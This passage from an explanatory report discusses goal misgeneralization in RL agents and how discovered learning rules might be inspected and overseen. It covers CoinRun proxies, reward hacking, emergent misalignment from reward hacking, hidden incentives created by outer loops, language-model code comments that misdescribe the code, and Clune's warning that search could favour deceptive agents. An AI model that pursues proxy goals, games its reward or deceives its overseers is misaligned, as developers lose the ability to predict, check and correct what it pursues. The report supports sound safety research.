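Langosco and colleagues also looked at the return estimates of PPO's critic, which were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. A visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. So training with a well-known hand-designed rule in a simple game had led to three different targets: the reward was for the coin, the critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and the policy was to move right.

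Other tasks gave similar results. In one, agents were rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys, although half were useless. In another task, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, although the reward had never favored color over shape.

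Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires training tasks varied enough to teach robust skills and a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common, so they expect the outcome to depend mostly on the biases of the model and the training algorithm. Agents should be more likely to learn proxies that are simpler than the real goal or that give more frequent feedback.

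But these experiments all used PPO, so they can't separate the effect of the learning rule from that of the network. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), compared algorithms. After training on levels with the coin at the right, a standard agent misgeneralized, while an agent trained with an algorithm called ACE pursued the coin. However, ACE also kept learning on the test levels, without rewards, so its agent had information the standard agent lacked.

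### Does an agent learn to pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that an agent trained on reward will not necessarily want reward, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In his example, an agent rewarded for putting trash in a can gets better at spotting trash and picking it up. Even if it later works out that a button controls the reward, it has no particular motive to press the button, because it has never earned reward for thinking about reward. Turner limits the argument to learning rules that, like PPO, adjust the policy directly without building a model of the environment.

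An answer in the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* objects that a learning rule that contains no plan for getting reward can still produce an agent that pursues it. For example, if only the left arm of a two-armed machine pays, a simple network with no inputs learns to choose that arm and keeps choosing it after the payout moves to the right. A recurrent network that sees its past rewards, as in RL², might instead pick the wrong arm five times after the payout moves and then change to the other, even with frozen weights.

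This is a good argument against assuming that agents inherit the limitations of the rule that trained them. It doesn't quite refute Turner, who defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In the two-armed example, getting the reward is the task, so the agent's choices can't show whether it pursues the reward or the task.

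Turner also doubts that an agent needs to pursue the training objective. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarizes his criticism of the common plan to capture what people want in a loss function, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that loss. He thinks each step contains an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. If he is right, a mismatch between the rule's target and the agent's goal is a failure only if the agent's goal is a bad one.

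Turner thinks the choice of RL algorithm might affect what agents come to pursue, and he allows that some algorithm might reliably produce reward optimizers. His claim that reward works by reinforcing behavior applies to any algorithm "as long as it uses reward to compute local updates". Some discovered rules don't meet this condition. In most tasks, Evolved Policy Gradients used the reward only in the outer loop, so the reward never directly strengthened anything in the agent. One would have to study the loss network to find out what that rule reinforces.

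### Rewards that a search invented

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) kept a standard policy gradient rule and used an outer loop to learn the reward. Their agents trained only on this learned reward, which a recurrent network computed from the agent's whole history so far. The outer loop adjusted the network to maximize the real reward over the agent's whole lifetime. Each agent's policy started from random weights, so the outer loop could affect it only through the learned reward.

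In a set of empty rooms with a hidden goal, the network learned to reward agents for visiting new places until they found the goal, and then for returning to it. In another grid world, agents had to collect a key before they could open a box. The key had no value in itself, but the learned reward encouraged agents to collect it.

The search's criterion and what the agent's training reinforced differed most clearly in a task with changing rewards. Object A was worth 1 or −1, object C was worth the opposite, and they swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward turned negative for agents that were still collecting the object worth 1. This made their policies more random, so they adapted faster when the swap came.

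This strategy worked extremely well over the agent's lifetime, so the difference between the learned reward and the real one was useful. It could become harmful if the environment changed. For example, if the swaps stopped, the learned reward might keep penalizing agents every 250 episodes for no benefit. Zheng and colleagues did not report testing this. They could describe what their network rewarded because it produced a single number at each step, and because they used small grid worlds where they knew the value of every object.

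### An outer loop can expose a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that adding an outer loop can change an agent's behavior even when the reward stays the same. They were concerned about systems that improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, could predict clicks better by making its users more predictable.

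In one test, an agent chooses at each step to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step but lowers the reward on the next step by 1. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the learning rule counted only the immediate reward. They wanted the agent to defect, because cooperation would mean it was influencing its own future situation.

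Krueger and colleagues trained agents in a game where cooperating on one step earns an agent more on the next. Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient rule, almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes the learning rates. In large populations, agents then often cooperated. Selection favored cooperative agents because their earlier cooperation raised their current reward, even though each agent's own learning rule did not favor cooperation.

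The same thing happened in a simulated news recommender. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. The researchers tried moving each agent between copies of its environment, so that other agents benefited from its earlier actions. This mostly solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well for the recommender.

Population-based training copies an agent's weights as well as its settings, so it selects agents directly. A search like DiscoRL's passes on only a rule, which makes this experiment weaker evidence about discovered rules than it may seem. Such a search could still have a similar effect. If its criterion counts later rewards, it may favor a rule that teaches agents to cooperate, even if the designers set each agent's discount factor to 0 to prevent cooperation. Anyone who later used the frozen rule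 would train cooperative agents without running an outer loop.

### Do reward and data matter more?

Hand-designed rules also have biases that people don't fully understand. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, the hand-designed method behind DQN, on the same test with no outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, which the researchers had tried to prevent. This happened because agents mostly repeat their last action, so Q-learning estimates the value of cooperating mainly from steps that follow cooperation, when rewards are higher, and the value of defecting mainly from steps that follow defection.

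Changing the training data can also have a large effect on which goals an agent acquires. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced misgeneralization by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

In the two-feature example, once training includes some levels with a coin alone and a correct output of 1, the only weights that fit every level are (1, 0). Any rule that keeps reducing the error will eventually reach them. The data therefore determine the final weights, and the rule affects how long training takes to reach them. If 2% of levels have a coin alone, a rule that learns three times faster on the wall corrects the mistake only about a quarter more slowly than one that learns at equal rates.

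The reward can also matter more than the learning rule. Zheng and colleagues discovered a reward using actor-critic agents, and Q-learning agents then learned from it successfully, even though they use a quite different learning rule.

Better data only help with ambiguities that someone has noticed. In a maze where the reward was cheese near the upper right corner, agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until it could appear in quite a large area. A capable system trained on many tasks would encounter far more features that happen to occur together, and nobody could separate them all. In the remaining cases, the biases of the learning rule and the network would determine which feature the system learned to pursue.

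People also have years of experience with PPO's failures, but none with those of a newly discovered rule. If the rule is opaque, they can't make up for this by reading its formula. If many developers adopted the rule, it could give all their agents the same bias. These are reasons to test a discovered rule carefully before using it widely, but they don't show that its agents would have worse goals.

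### A direct comparison

None of these experiments compared the goals of agents trained on the same ambiguous task with a discovered rule and with a hand-designed one. The simplest comparison would train some agents with Disco103 and others with PPO, using the same levels and the same kind of network. Training would stop when each agent reached the same return, because otherwise a less skilled agent might appear to have a different goal. Researchers would then move the coin and measure how often each agent finished the level without collecting it, excluding runs in which the agent died. If that rate had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across agents trained with the same rule, 20 agents per rule would give the difference between rules a standard error of about 3 points.

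CoinRun would be a poor choice for this test. It belongs to ProcGen, which was used in the search for Disco103, and its standard levels have the coin at the right-hand end, so the search may already have favored rules whose agents quickly learn to run right. New mazes with red doors would be a fairer test.

The researchers should vary the data as well as the rule. If switching rules changed the rate of misgeneralization by 5 percentage points and adding a few unambiguous levels changed it by 50, developers would do better to focus on the levels.

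A stronger experiment would vary the tasks used to search for a learning rule. Some searches would use only tasks in which an object's position predicts the reward, and others only tasks in which its color does. Each resulting rule would then train new agents on tasks where position and color predict the reward equally well. If the agents' preferences depended on which search had produced their rule, the rule must have carried over a bias from its meta-training tasks. This effect seems more likely for a loss network that receives the agent's observations than for a rule like LPG, so the experiment should include both. Each kind of search would need several repeats, since any single search could produce an unusual rule. Ten searches the size of Gaspard's would take around 6,000 GPU-hours.

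Language models would need a separate test because they have already read about reward before RL begins, a case that Turner said he had not yet analyzed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) could be a starting point. It studies whether models that learn to exploit flaws in their reward also start to misbehave in other ways. Its code, data and trained models have been released, so other researchers could repeat the training with a different learning rule and compare how the models behave outside the training tasks.

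## Can a learned rule be read and checked before it is used?

People can read a discovered rule if the search produced a formula or code, and researchers have worked out some of what learned networks do. But reading a rule rarely shows what an agent trained with it will pursue. Researchers have to test agents to find that out, and a readable rule is useful mainly because it suggests what to test.

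### What a formula can reveal

When a learned rule is a formula, a person can work out consequences that no experiment has shown. DQNReg, for example, trains agents as if every reward were 0.05 lower. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.03 for every step that it keeps a machine running. It can also switch the machine off, which ends the episode and gives a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, running the machine forever is worth 0.03/(1 − 0.99) = 3, so a DQN agent with accurate estimates keeps it on. Under DQNReg, each step of running counts as −0.02, so running forever is worth −2. Switching off is worth −0.05, so the agent switches the machine off immediately.

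Someone can find this problem without training an agent, but they have to think of a task with an off switch. The calculation also assumes exact value estimates, which large networks don't have.

In other cases, reading the formula does not reveal the problem. Researchers had known PPO's formula for years before the CoinRun experiments, and it contains nothing about walls or running right. They had to move the coin to discover that PPO agents ignored it. What an agent learns to associate with reward also depends on its network and the levels it plays.

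Small effects can also build up. An extra change of one millionth per update is too small to notice, but it moves a weight by 5 over five million updates if nothing offsets it. An agent's behavior affects what it experiences next, so a small early difference can change all the data it later learns from.

### Evolved code and its comments

In the RLDiscover project, one search improved SAC by only 1.4% on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. Li and colleagues read the winning program and found that three of its five parts were essentially the same as in the starting code, including the squared-error loss, which almost every other winning program had replaced. They concluded that the search had explored too little, not that the task had no room for improvement. They could not have distinguished these explanations from the score alone. A search from stronger starting code then gained 27.3%,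 which supports their conclusion. Still, this is weak evidence that reading code improves searches, because they tried the stronger code on all nine walking and running tasks, whatever the first programs looked like.

Li and colleagues also describe how code can mislead a reader. All 17 winning SAC programs contain a PPO-style training section that never runs. In three of the four DQN programs, the change that the language model's comments describe as the main improvement is in code that never runs.

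The PPO program for Hopper has what looks like a sign error, which turns the usual bonus for randomness into a penalty. The program still raised the average return from 1,920 to 3,526. Someone reading the code might have rejected a good program because of the reversed sign, but no one could have found it from the score alone.

Reading a program is most useful for predicting goals when the program changes the reward, as many of these do. The one for Cheetah run multiplies the reward by five and adds a curiosity bonus. One driving program adds a penalty for getting stuck. A program for opening drawers adds a bonus for intermediate progress, which shrinks during training but never disappears. Each addition gives the agent something to pursue besides the original reward, and a reader can see it before training anything. Reading can also be reassuring, as with three of the SAC programs, where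 the change to the value target fades out by the end of training and leaves SAC's usual target.

Li and colleagues say they checked every winning program for reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. But the appendix they cite for their criteria describes the discovered mechanisms and gives no criteria, so readers can't tell what the check would have caught.

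### Looking inside a network

The most detailed study of opaque rules concerns optimizers, not RL rules. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained a separate recurrent network to act as the optimizer on each of four small tasks, the largest of which was training an image classifier with 82,250 parameters. Each network received only the gradient as input. All four had lower average loss during training than three hand-designed optimizers, even though the researchers had tuned each hand-designed optimizer over 2,500 combinations of settings.

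They used two methods to find out how the networks worked. First, they held a network's memory fixed, fed the network a range of gradients and plotted how far it moved the weight. The slope of this curve is the effective learning rate. Second, they found states in which the memory stops changing and approximated the network near them with a linear equation.

A made-up optimizer with one number of memory, h, shows what these methods can find. For each gradient g, it computes

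h' = tanh(0.9h + 0.1g)

and moves the weight by −0.01h'. The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged but never exceeds 1. When h and g are small, h' is therefore close to 0.9h + 0.1g, a running total in which old gradients fade by 10% per step. This is momentum, a standard technique in hand-designed optimizers. If h = 0, a gradient of 1 gives h' = 0.1, but a gradient of 30 gives 0.995 instead of 3, so a single huge gradient can't cause a huge step. After that huge gradient, the slope at g = 0 is also only about half what it was, which means the optimizer has halved its learning rate.

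Maheswaranathan and colleagues found all three mechanisms in their learned optimizers. In some cases, the rate at which old gradients faded exactly matched the best hand-tuned value for momentum. Two of the optimizers also had a built-in schedule that changed the learning rate over time even when the gradient was zero. The optimizers lowered the learning rate after large gradients, which is an old idea, but they did it in a new way.

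These results show that a network that seems opaque at first can turn out to contain familiar parts, but the researchers say they don't fully understand how the parts work together. DiscoRL's rule would be much harder to analyze. The optimizers turned one gradient at a time into one weight change, which a researcher can plot as a curve, while DiscoRL's meta-network receives actions, rewards and hundreds of predictions over many time steps.

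Oh and colleagues report that the extra predictions made by DiscoRL's agents contain information about important events in the fairly near future, such as large rewards, and about the policy's future entropy. Entropy measures how random the agent's choices are. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit, while one with odds of 99 to 1 has about 0.08 bits.

This describes what the agents predict but doesn't explain how the meta-network turns those predictions into targets. Researchers could test whether the rule uses the information about entropy by removing that information from the predictions and measuring how the targets change. Luo's experiment with the rule's memory was a test of this type. It showed that the memory matters but didn't show what the memory stores.

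Outsiders can run such tests on Disco103 because DeepMind released its weights. Oh and colleagues also made the whole search deterministic and able to save its state, so DeepMind could replay it to find when a particular feature of the rule appeared.

### Turning a network into a formula

Distillation can sometimes replace an opaque network with a readable formula. Goldie and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find the formula that reproduced a network's outputs on made-up inputs with the smallest squared error. Their software can also balance accuracy against simplicity, but they found that agents performed better when trained with the most accurate formula, which can be harder to read.

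Distilling a rule into a formula works poorly when the rule has many inputs. For the memoryless version of the optimizer OPEN, the search returned almost constant formulas. Goldie and colleagues did not attempt to distill rules with memory. One such rule, LPG, has 19 inputs at each time step, so a formula covering 20 steps would need 380 variables. Two of the distilled optimizer formulas also produced invalid numbers on unseen tasks.

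They rated interpretability as bad for networks, medium for distilled formulas and good for language model code. The formulas contain many unexplained constants, while the language model's proposals come with plain-language explanations. These ratings were subjective, and the explanations shouldn't be relied on, because comments in the RLDiscover programs were misleading.

A formula can also have a low average error and still miss the network's rare behavior. Suppose it matches the network on 99.9% of inputs and is off by 1 on the rest. Its mean squared error is only 0.001, but if each update uses one input, the two differ on 5,000 of five million updates. If these include the moments when an agent first finds a reward, the formula and the network could train very different agents.

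Researchers therefore also need to train agents with the formula itself. Discovered Policy Optimisation passed this test, even though its formula left out the original network's sharp spikes. But the test compared only returns, so the spikes could still have affected the agents' goals.

### Where oversight could act

Checks are possible at four points, and each can miss something.

| What to examine | A possible check | What it could miss |
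|---|---|---|
| The outer loop's criterion | Consider whether a rule could score well by training agents that people don't want | Rules with equal scores whose agents have different goals |
| The meta-training tasks | Count how often something like position predicts the reward as well as the intended goal does | Coincidences nobody thought to count |
| The frozen rule | Give it two experiences that differ in one respect and compare the updates | Effects that appear only over long training |
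| Agents trained with the rule | Separate features that always appeared together in training | Situations outside the tests, and larger agents |

People usually choose the criterion and the tasks, so they can examine both before running a search, even if the resulting rule is opaque. In CoinRun, for example, counting the coin's positions would show that it is always at the right-hand end.

Developers could combine these checks in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. A safety case for a large training run has to come before the run, so it can't include tests of the finished agent and would have to rely on evidence about the rule, the data and smaller agents. A new opaque rule lacks PPO's track record, so developers could use it to train agents of several sizes and check whether their goals change with size. DeepMind's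 reports that DiscoRL works for larger agents are about the agents' performance, not their goals.

### Rules that keep changing

A frozen rule is easier to check because past test results still apply to it. The released weights of Disco103 don't change, so anyone can repeat an earlier test on the same rule. But the rule's memory changes as an agent trains, so testers would still need to follow agents through whole lifetimes.

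If an outer loop kept adjusting a rule during deployment, tests of the rule would soon be out of date. If a full evaluation took a week and the rule changed every hour, it would have changed 168 times before the results arrived. Checks would then have to focus on the procedure that changes the rule and the limits on those changes.

A learned rule is much easier to check when the outer loop can change very little. If it can change only the discount factor, and only between 0.9 and 0.99, the agent looks roughly 10 to 100 steps ahead. Testers can try both ends of the range and several values in between. A network with thousands of weights has too many possible settings to test this way.

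*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues more broadly that people have to keep updating the constraints on systems that continually produce new behavior. The objectives of these systems can change over their lifetime, so constraints that worked earlier may stop working. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* warns that such systems are more dangerous when they act directly on the world, especially if they keep learning while they do. It suggests borrowing RL methods that make exploration safer or limit an agent's side effects.

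These concerns apply only partly to existing discovered rules. DiscoRL's search used a fixed criterion and a list of tasks chosen by people, and it ended before anyone used the rule. Agents that rewrite their own code, like those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, are closer to what the two papers describe.

### Control and creativity

In a 2019 paper, Clune warned that AI-GAs may be more dangerous than AI built by hand. He thought people would have less control over the resulting AI's values, and that competition in simulated worlds could favor agents that deceive or use violence. Researchers who build a system piece by piece would also better understand what each part does. Because an AI-GA might improve suddenly, the first scientist to build one might realize it only afterwards.

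Clune conceded that ordinary neural networks were already so hard to understand that further opacity might make little difference. He thought the critical question was how well people would understand AI around the time it became very powerful. He still supported the research because he expected its benefits to outweigh its risks, and he wanted society to know about the risks in advance. He also called on AI-GA researchers to do safety research themselves.

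A year later, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) asked whether people can control a creative search without losing the inventions they want from it. New RL algorithms were among its examples of what such a search might design. It compared the designer of the search to the regulator of an economy, who sets the incentives but doesn't choose the products.

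They also argue that it can be good for agents to depart from the goal of the search that produced them. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but people also came to value things like justice and creativity. This shows that a mismatch isn't always bad, but it is weak reassurance about AI, because people judge the result of evolution by their own values, and an AI that departed from its search's goal might not share those values.

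Ecoffet and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether people can steer such processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But the cane toads people released in Australia caused great ecological damage and did not solve the problem they were brought in for.

One proposed experiment would suit learning rules well. Researchers would run a search for a while, copy it, and continue each copy with different random numbers. If the copies produced rules that gave agents similar goals, researchers could learn something about the next search from checks on this one. If the goals differed widely, every new rule would need its own tests. Another proposal is to search for as many different behaviors as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall. Researchers could measure the downside of controlling the search this way by counting the useful behaviors lost.

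They also call for automatic interpretation methods, because people may not be able to keep up with a search that produces new kinds of network. They make few confident recommendations.

### Is it enough to test the agent?

One could argue that inspecting a learned rule is unnecessary, because only the agents trained with it act in the world. If an agent behaves well in thorough tests, it may not matter whether a person, a formula or an opaque network directed its training. Developers already depend on such tests for agents trained with PPO, because they can't predict from its formula what those agents will pursue.

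This is a strong argument for agents in games and simulators, where failures do little harm. It is weaker when rare failures matter. If an agent passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can have 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 0.1%. But an agent that makes a million decisions a day could have a failure rate just under 0.1% and fail almost 1,000 times a day.

The tests also have to include situations where a fault would show. The CoinRun agents could have passed any number of tests with the coin at the right-hand end. Knowing the rule and its meta-training tasks can help in choosing these situations. DQNReg's formula is a reason to test agents on a task they can end early, and the coin's fixed position in the standard CoinRun levels is a reason to test with the coin elsewhere.

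Testing each agent separately also becomes inefficient when many developers use the same rule, because a good result for one agent is little evidence about another with a different network and different tasks. If an agent can reach outside systems during training, it could do damage before anyone tests the finished version, so developers would need evidence about the rule before training starts.
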